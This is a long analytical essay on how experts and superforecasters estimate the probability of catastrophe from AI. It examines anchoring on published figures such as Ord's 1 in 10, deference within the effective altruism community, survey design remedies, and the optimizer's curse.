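The tournament's organisers wanted participants to persuade each other openly. In a Delphi study, by contrast, experts answer anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep people from following whoever has the most status. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In three rounds, the panel rated 24 kinds of risk that AI poses over the next five years.

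The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. The highest figure in the published ranking of the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions in place, five risks remained above 10%. These estimates are much higher than the tournament's 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold here was far lower, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

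The headline figures are panel averages, so they do not show how far individuals moved. An average can stay the same while individual ratings move toward it from both sides. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers should be able to measure how much the spread of ratings narrowed between rounds and whether people who began far from the average moved furthest.

A narrower spread of ratings would still have several possible causes. Some experts may correct a misreading of a definition, which is one aim of the method and is not anchoring. Others may learn from their peers' reasons, or drift towards the average because they can see it. Experts whose first ratings were extreme may also move towards the middle merely because they answered carelessly the first time. Showing half of the experts only their peers' ratings, and the other half only the reasons, would help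 distinguish these causes.

The wording of the scale also affected the results. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the descriptions of its levels could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they chose for convenience. The panel rated the risk to AI welfare, but the scale included no harms to AI systems. Several experts said their ratings on this item reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how important they thought the risk was.

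The study's introduction reports that forecasters in the tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the AI experts' median, and the introduction leaves out the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%. Anyone who learns about the tournament there sees only one of two estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On these questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better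 than educated members of the public.

The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI. For three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

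This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, because people who expect slow progress also tend to expect less danger this century. Among the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. So if the two groups agreed about when advanced AI would arrive, the experts' median would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

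The institute also tested whether forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolved within three years correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had consistently given low estimates, one might suspect that the high ones came from bias or poor judgment. So far, however, short-range accuracy does not indicate whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

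This result also doesn't rule out anchoring. A forecaster may predict benchmark scores well by following a trend and still take her probability of extinction from a published figure. Two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did better than individual forecasters on the resolved questions, but neither is much use for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

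Skill at predicting other people's answers, measured by reciprocal scores, had seemed a more promising guide. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. High scores may therefore partly measure familiarity with the superforecasters' usual numbers, and someone who knows those numbers well could also have anchored on them.

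On the resolved questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Medians work well when some people guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, but they don't correct an error that everyone shares. If the list of published estimates, or the request for a percentage, pushed most of the forecasts for 2100 in the same direction, the median would have shifted that way too.

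## Published probabilities as anchors in the effective altruism community

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. They publish probabilities of catastrophe to help choose between causes such as AI and pandemics, and because their community encourages people to give a number even when they know very little. titotal connects this habit with the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics", which members still cite regularly.

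Once someone publishes a rough guess, other people may see it before making their own. The 2022 tournament's list of earlier forecasts included several from the effective altruism community, but many AI risk specialists would have known them for years.

### The figures in circulation

The best-known figure comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and the total risk from all causes at about 1 in 6. Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, since he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. At that level of precision, 1 in 10 could stand for anything from about 3% to 32%.

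Ord gave his estimates as odds, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. The public's estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds after showing examples of rare events, but Ord's estimate for AI was high even though he had considered rare events too. He is only one person, and he may have settled on the figure before he chose the format, but his example suggests that a specialist's high estimate can stay high when it is given as odds.

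The figure has since spread beyond the community, not always with its original meaning. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes Ord's estimates in a table of expert opinion and calls them "very approximate". It describes them as probabilities of human extinction, but they cover every kind of existential catastrophe. Anyone who uses his 1 in 10 as a guide to extinction alone therefore starts from too high a number.

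Also in 2020, Michael Aird put together a public database of existential risk estimates. Aird (2020) listed nine for AI:

| Estimate by | Year | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk (median) | 2008 | 5% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | 33%, 40% or 50% | Humanity not surviving AI |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | 0–10% | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years |
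| AI researchers (median) | 2017 | 5% | Extremely bad long-run outcome |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | About 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
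| James Fodor | 2020 | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, by one route |

Five of the nine estimates are 5% or 10%. Aird warned that the estimates were probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures or talked at length. But Ord's book cannot explain the whole cluster, since three of those five figures predate it. If published numbers do act as anchors, they may have influenced Ord too.

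The database also makes casual remarks look like considered estimates. Christiano said that he had made up his 10% and would give different numbers if asked again. His figure has its own row in the spreadsheet, as does the median from a conference, though Aird recorded the caveat beside it.

The database may have influenced the tournament. Six of the seven figures in the tournament's list match rows in the database, and the other matches Carlsmith's 5%, which he published later. Whoever compiled the list could have used the database or read the same literature. The highest figure on the list was 10%, and it left out the estimates of 33% to 50% that Aird had also recorded. If the list anchored participants, the selection of estimates would have affected their forecasts.

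Copying can also change a figure. Fodor's estimate is 0.05% in the database, but Hadshar's forum post on the tournament's results gives it as 0.0005%, which is 100 times too low. Someone probably converted 0.05% to the decimal 0.0005 and then added a percent sign.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered prizes for analyses that changed them. It gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered similar prizes for changing its forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

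The probabilities came from one employee, Nick Beckstead, who described them as the odds at which he would be willing to bet either way. He thought Carlsmith's estimates were reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall. Carlsmith's first premise is that advanced AI will be possible and affordable. His probabilities for the other five premises multiply to about 8%, roughly half of Beckstead's figure. An entrant who persuaded Beckstead to lower his figure to 8% would still have missed the lower threshold.

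The same view can also supply two quite different anchors. The Future Fund's 15% estimate assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, but Hadshar's post lists it as 5.8% to allow for the possibility that AGI does not arrive by then. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Linear interpolation between these gives 39% for 2070, and 39% of 15% is 5.8%.

The prize paid people to argue against the published number, so it did not simply spread an anchor. But its thresholds also suggested a range for reasonable disagreement. An entrant who argued that the risk was 0.01% could win no more than one who argued that it was 2%. Entrants also had to persuade the people who held the original view, although a panel of superforecasters could award smaller prizes to entries that the fund had overlooked. One commenter asked for judges who were less worried about AI, because opinions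 in the community "tend to cluster quite strongly". Another thought it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views.

The fund never properly tested whether large prizes could shift an established estimate. FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was open, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller replacement contest with $225,000 in prizes. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the tournament, whose results it considered "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The superforecasters in that tournament had given estimates far below Ord's and Beckstead's, so the award counts against the claim that the community rewards only people who repeat its numbers.

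### From one estimate to a consensus

titotal imagines how a single guess could become the accepted view. A prominent thinker writes a report on a new danger, such as mirror bacteria (synthetic microbes built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules), and throws out 5% as the probability of doom. A few colleagues read it, and later anchor on the figure or defer to it when someone asks for their own. Everyone else then notices that several clever people say about 5%, and decides to say the same. Soon 5% is the "moderate" position. If the first thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

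A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a specialist would privately put the risk at 1%, but gives equal weight to a published estimate of 10%. Averaging the two in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) gives the geometric mean of odds, the same average that Bates used:

private view: 1% = odds of 1/99

published figure: 10% = odds of 1/9

average: √(1/99 × 1/9) = 1/29.8

stated probability: 1 ÷ (1 + 29.8) = 3.2%

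The published figure has more than tripled her estimate. The table shows the same calculation for other private views and for titotal's alternative world, in which the published figure is 0.1%.

| Private view | Stated view if the published figure is 10% | Stated view if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.7% |

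People whose private views range from 0.1% to 90% end up between 1% and 50% in one world and between 0.1% and 8.7% in the other. The equal weighting is only an assumption. It is close to the anchoring indexes of 0.4 to 0.5 that were common in experiments, but those experiments measured distance by subtraction, and few of their participants had a settled view.

The model also exposes a weakness in titotal's story. Suppose the first thinker publishes 10%, and everyone else privately believes 1%. Each newcomer gives half the weight to her own view and half to the average of everything published so far. The second person then says 3.2%, the third 2.4% and the tenth about 1.6%. The original figure loses influence as other people publish theirs, even though each of them has moved towards it. For the first number to stay influential, people have to keep returning to it or feel uncomfortable about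 straying from it. Ord's estimate might stay influential because it appears in a popular book that people still quote. Listing it beside eight others in a database should reduce its influence.

Influence of this kind also reduces how much a survey can tell us. If *n* people give estimates and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent estimates:

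n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, estimates from 50 people are worth about 3 independent estimates, since 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 3.2. The margin of error is about four times as wide as it would be for 50 independent estimates. Adding more people hardly helps, because even a million estimates with this correlation would be worth no more than 3.3 independent ones.

Nobody knows how correlated AI risk specialists' errors are, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula gives the same answer whether the errors are correlated because the specialists anchored on Ord, deferred to the same colleague or believed the same mistaken argument. Shared errors make people's answers agree more closely, so a group with less independent information can look more certain.

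### Whom people say they defer to

The most direct evidence of influence concerns AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on this question. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. Weighting first choices more heavily than second or third ones barely changed the ranking.

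A few people therefore have great influence, and their views are not independent of one another. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the people named less often may also have deferred to the leading ones, in which case respondents who named them were indirectly deferring to Cotra or Yudkowsky.

The many "myself" answers are harder to interpret. Readers of the results pointed out that having one's own view is fashionable in the community, and that people may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they lack one. Clarke also notes that deferring to someone is not clearly distinct from checking that person's assumptions and agreeing with them. Someone who read Cotra's report closely and accepted its conclusion could honestly have answered either "myself" or "Cotra".

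The survey did not ask about the probability of catastrophe, but the post that launched it, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggested that people should also be clearer about deference when they discuss that probability. One of its sample statements is from somebody who defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Such open deference may be sensible. It does harm only when a listener mistakes the borrowed figure for an independent estimate.

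In the forum discussion *broad timelines*, one contributor tries to avoid "deference cascades" by stating probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others. The contributor admits that their own views are hard to separate from deference, because they formed those views by talking to many people.

### Meetings and familiarity

In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk. This does not show that the experts picked up the community's numbers, because people who already think that AI could kill everyone have a good reason to seek out others who think so. The 42% also covers experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

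In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar association between concern and knowledge of the literature. Field asked them how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, including self-preservation. Those who knew this term better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

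Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly correlated with lower concern, but the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which means that one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation may come from a handful of people. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the statement that risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are consistent with a group of just seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

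Even a strong correlation would have several explanations. Someone who knows the term "instrumental convergence" has probably seen Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, but she has also read the arguments, possibly because she was already worried. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field also ran an experiment on persuasion. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the article. This is some evidence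 that AI experts do not adopt a new view just because they have read it. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment would have detected only large effects. Participants also rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities, so the experiment could not have detected anchoring on a number.

### Specialists far from 10%

Many specialists' estimates are far from Ord's figure, which suggests that it is not a powerful anchor. Shlegeris said 50% in the year Ord published his. Fodor replied to Ord with an estimate 200 times lower than Ord's, though he considered only one route to catastrophe and did not want anyone to take his number very seriously. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero.

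Colleagues at one organisation can disagree almost as much as strangers. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, four employees of Open Philanthropy gave 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. They presumably knew many of the same reports. Four people are a tiny sample, but they had plainly not settled on a shared estimate.

Several groups of specialists also gave estimates well above Ord's 10%. The two specialist surveys published in 2021 had medians of 10% and 30%. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project began at 25%, and the median at the 2026 summit was also 25%, although that question covered disempowerment from any cause. An anchor of 10% would have pulled such estimates down. In the log-odds model, a person who states 30% after giving equal weight to Ord's 10% must have a private estimate of 62%. So if specialists did anchor strongly on Ord, correcting for it would raise their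 estimates.

Anchoring could therefore have inflated these estimates only if the anchor was a higher figure. Several higher figures have now been published. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% for a catastrophic outcome, and a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Bengio gave his figure in 2023, so it cannot have influenced answers to the 2021 surveys, but it could have influenced later ones.

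People can also arrive at an estimate of a few percent without a famous source. AI researchers gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, four years before Ord's book, and again in 2022. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey gave 2% for extinction from AI, and probably few of them had read the community's literature. These groups' answers may have been close to the specialists' simply because everyone was answering in percentages.

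People could also arrive at similar numbers independently because of a mistaken idea of modesty. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who has to estimate the probability of a major eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. If AI researchers reason as Ed does, many of them could give 5% without having seen anyone else's answer.

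### Pressure to sound moderate

Some people may give a lower number than they believe to avoid looking alarmist. Field notes that online debate about AI risk has become tribal, with "doomer" used as an insult. The tournament participant who thought others were afraid to go above Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates was describing the same worry. In such cases, a respected estimate limits how high a number people will report, rather than anchoring what they believe.

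Suppose five specialists privately believe 1%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If none is willing to state a figure above 10%, they report 1%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The median falls from 20% to 10%, and the mean from 29% to 7%. If each instead averages their own estimate equally with a published 10%, in log odds, they report 3%, 7%, 14%, 21% and 40%. Both processes lower the high estimates, but anchoring also raises the low ones.

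The pressure probably depends on the audience. A professor who tells a newspaper that the risk is 40% may worry about her reputation, while a researcher at an AI safety organisation who says 0.1% may seem to belittle his colleagues' work, and perhaps his own. titotal suggests that safety researchers may also want to believe the risk is high, because it means they are saving humanity rather than solving technical problems in software. People's public statements include only what they were willing to say, so they cannot show which pressure is stronger.

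### Why the record cannot identify the cause

An AI risk specialist who has read Ord and puts the risk at 8% may have anchored on his figure, deferred to him, or reached a similar view from the same arguments. She may also have believed 8% before she heard of effective altruism, and joined the movement because of that belief. Her survey answer would be the same in all four cases.

Each of these processes can produce clusters of similar estimates, so a cluster does not show which one was at work. A wide spread does not rule out anchoring, because the estimates might have been further apart without Ord's book, and answers in the model range from 1% to 50% when everyone gives half the weight to the same figure. There is rarely a record of what specialists would have said without a published number, because most gave their first public estimate after years of reading and talking to one another.

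Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is a partial exception. He described his 5% as his opinion before taking other people's views into account. Aird notes that Shah seems to have raised it to about 9% later in 2020, because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI improves in sudden jumps. Such a specific reason suggests that an argument changed his mind. But the new figure was also close to the one Ord had published that year, and even Shah may not have known whether he would have stopped at 9% if Ord had written 1 in 100.

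## Better ways of asking, and the case for not using the numbers

Survey organisers can improve the way they ask for estimates, but they cannot undo any influence published figures have already had. Some evidence supports several remedies for anchoring and framing effects, though nearly all of it comes from people who are not AI experts. Some critics think no improvement would make the answers fit to guide policy.

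### A private estimate first

The simplest precaution is to have people write down an estimate before they see anyone else's. This makes the influence of later figures measurable, though it doesn't prevent it. The 2022 tournament took its first forecasts in private. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at that stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. He put little weight on the change in the experts' median, since other things were happening at the time and many experts had dropped out.

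A private estimate is useful only if the respondent gives it before seeing any relevant number. The tournament's organisers could have held back their list of published forecasts until the second round. Specialists who read Ord years ago have already seen his estimate, so the method works best with AI researchers who have never given one of their own.

People tend to stick to a number once they have written it down, so asking them twice may be a worse way to find out what they think after considering all the evidence.

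### Two formats, then a choice

A survey could also ask for the same probability as a percentage and as odds, and have respondents resolve any conflict. Suppose a researcher answers 2% near the start and 1 in 100,000 twenty minutes later. The survey then shows her that 2% is 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times her second answer, and asks which is closer to her view. She may realise that she meant only "unlikely" both times.

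Nobody seems to have tried asking AI experts the same question in two forms and having them reconcile their answers. People who are good with numbers will convert their first answer instead of thinking again, so matching answers prove little. Reconciling the answers makes them consistent but not necessarily accurate, and the result will look more certain than it is, so organisers should also publish both original answers.

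*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after the tournament, and a reader responded by suggesting two related checks. The first was to ask for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, say, or between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrow it down. This makes small answers as easy to give as large ones, but it again gives respondents a set of ranges to choose from, and in AI Impacts' poll of the public, buttons marked with low ranges were associated with lower estimates.

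The second check was to show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would see that she has attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number. This would also catch people who assign a higher risk to loss of control of AI than to AI in general.

### Comparisons with known risks

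Karger showed his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, why reference examples help. He asked her for the chance that a given person in the United States would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000.

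The example worked because Rodriguez already had a sensible idea of how the two dangers compared and lacked only a sense of scale. For extinction from AI, people disagree about the comparison as well. Lightning also happened to be within a factor of six of the right answer. If Karger had mentioned a much rarer or much more common cause of death, it might have helped Rodriguez less. For extinction, nobody knows which examples are close to the right answer.

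Morris described a plan to ask people whether a risk was higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. That is also the first step of a standard anchoring experiment, so the known risk could act as an anchor. Organisers could test for this by varying the starting point. Half the respondents would first compare AI extinction with an event of probability 1 in 10, and the other half with one of probability 1 in a million. Both groups would then move up or down through other events until they found one that seemed about as likely as AI extinction. The starting points are five orders of magnitude apart. If the groups gave median answers of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000, which are two orders apart, the anchoring index on a log scale would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, and the organisers would know not to trust the method.

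An employee commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement said that a project on low probabilities was already under way. To study small probabilities directly, the institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and to score them in simulated worlds where the organisers set, and therefore know, the true probability of every event.

By September 2024, a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but he did not say which and was unsure the result would hold. The institute does not appear to have published the final results.

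Researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answer, so even a clear result would not show that a method works for extinction. Karger suggests moving gradually from questions with reliable base rates towards extinction. A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past. Deaths by lightning this year have a reliable one. The chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years has a less reliable one, because technology may change. If a method keeps working as the base rate becomes less relevant, researchers have more reason to trust it on questions that have no base rate.

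### Opposing arguments and prizes for prediction

Asking the German car experts to argue against a number made them less anchored. Listing arguments did not reduce anchoring among the students who estimated Helmut Kohl's election chances, and the arguments they listed also swayed their estimates. A survey that asked only why AI might be safe would therefore replace one bias with another. A fairer survey would ask each respondent, in random order, why her first estimate might be ten times too high and why it might be ten times too low.

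Established disagreements seem harder to shift, since eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the concerned experts. Morris proposed a stricter procedure, in which each side must show that it understands an argument before replying, and both agree in advance which near-term events would change their minds.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward long-range forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a version that randomly assigns top forecasters to separate teams and, within days, scores each team on how well it predicted the other's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully does best by doing the same.

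A trial with 1,500 members of the public gave the method some support. One group of 500 simply answered questions whose answers would soon be known, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. Karger reported that the two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

The trial does not show that reciprocal scoring reduces anchoring, and the method could make anchoring worse on AI risk. If both teams know that Ord said 1 in 10, each can expect the other to stay near his figure, so the safest prediction is close to it. Karger and colleagues recognise that the rules must prevent collusion and lazy guessing, but teams can coordinate on a famous number without colluding. Karger also noted that anyone paid to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50%. The method passes on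 whatever bias the predicted group has. Its designers want to treat it cautiously until it is shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

### The missing experiment

None of these remedies shows how much a question's format affects AI experts' answers. To find out, researchers would need to extend the four-way test that AI Impacts could run (percentages or "1 in X" odds, with or without reference examples) to AI risk specialists and superforecasters, and randomly assign experts of each kind to the four versions.

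Respondents in every arm should answer a question about the same event by the same date, before any other question about risk. The examples should use the same format as the answer, and both formats should allow an answer of zero. Afterwards, respondents should say whether they had given anyone an estimate before. If settled views protect people from the effect of format, the answers of those who had already given an estimate should differ less between formats.

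The number of people needed depends on how much answers vary. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, took two orders of magnitude as a typical standard deviation, based on the spread of answers in expert surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one order of magnitude between two arms, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² = 62.7, or 63 people

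The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Four arms need 252 people from each group, or 756 altogether.

| Group | Needed | Took part in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 252 | 2,778 (AI Impacts, 2023) |
| AI risk specialists | 252 | 75 (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020) |
| Superforecasters | 252 | 89 (tournament, 2022) |

AI researchers are plentiful, but the other two groups may be too small. With 88 superforecasters, or 22 per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 50-fold or more. Combining the arms with and without examples would put 44 people in each format and reduce the smallest reliably detectable shift to 16-fold. That is enough to test titotal's suggestion that asking for odds might lower superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, but the experiment would probably miss a threefold effect.

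Fewer people might be enough. Most of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates for 2100 within a range of about three orders of magnitude, which suggests a standard deviation closer to one order of magnitude than two. If it is one, each arm would need 16 people. But testing whether examples change the effect of the format takes more people than measuring either effect alone. Detecting a change of one order of magnitude in the format's effect would take about 126 people per arm if the standard deviation is two.

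If groups asked in different formats gave similar answers, there would be much less reason to suspect that asking for percentages creates the experts' high estimates. Widely different answers would still not show which format was right.

### Whether any estimate deserves to guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgment. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show that they can judge very rare events. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they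 can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

Forecasters can be tested on events that happen only once, so the lack of precedent is not a complete objection. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes tournaments funded by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. With enough such questions, researchers can check whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Forecasters have also shown some skill over longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined judgments from 1988 and 1997 about risks up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation.

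Extinction is very different from anything forecasters have practised on. The founders of superforecasting claim less for it than its admirers sometimes do. When critics accused them of presenting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this was never the goal. They had set out to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that the superforecasters' record does not guarantee that their 0.38% estimate is accurate.

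*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a response from the critics, who write as risk and insurance practitioners, asks whether refining an estimate from 15% to 17% would matter in any practical situation. It probably wouldn't for AI either. But the disputed estimates differ by factors of eight, 250 or 600,000, and differences that large can change what a government should do.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

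titotal makes a different complaint, which is that the process of ranking threats inflates the ones at the top even if every estimator is unbiased. This is the optimizer's curse. A threat can reach the top of a list because it is dangerous or because someone overestimated it, and when estimates are very noisy the second reason dominates. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overvalued the item.

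titotal simulated an evaluator who examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The evaluator multiplies each true probability by a random error, which is within a factor of 100 in either direction about two-thirds of the time, and then picks the threat that looks worst. In one run that threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of causing extinction, while its true probability was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

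The curse inflates speculative threats more than well-understood ones. When titotal gave half the threats errors of only one order of magnitude, the worst-looking speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking well-understood one, but was typically only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war.

A commenter objected that the choice of parameters fully explains the result, because the threats' true probabilities span only about two orders of magnitude and the errors span about eight. titotal reran the model with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100 times. Another commenter correctly complained that the model excludes probable threats by assumption. With titotal's settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about 1 in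 1,000, so anyone in the model who estimates 5% is almost certain to be wrong.

The result depends mostly on the size of the errors. If they were typically half an order of magnitude instead of two, the same equations would give an overestimate of about four times, and correcting for it would lower an estimate of 10% to 2.5%. titotal inferred the size of the errors from the spread of experts' answers, but part of that spread may reflect loose use of tiny numbers. Better methods of asking would remove this part and show more accurately how large the curse is. But the true errors could also be larger than the spread suggests, because it doesn't capture errors that experts share.

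The argument also needs an explanation of how the curse affects someone who has only ever estimated the risk from AI. titotal answers that people ask about AI because others had already ranked it highly, and that respondents may anchor on those earlier estimates or share the beliefs behind them. This is possible, but the published estimates are not enough to confirm it.

### What numbers and ranges are good for

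Karger's defence of the estimates does not require them to be accurate. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he argued that people who discuss AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state their assumptions. Published figures give them a common starting point for saying whether they are more or less worried. Rodriguez added that "AI risk is high" could mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another. Karger compared the estimates to surveys of professional forecasters' inflation expectations, which have run since the 1960s and show how opinion changes.

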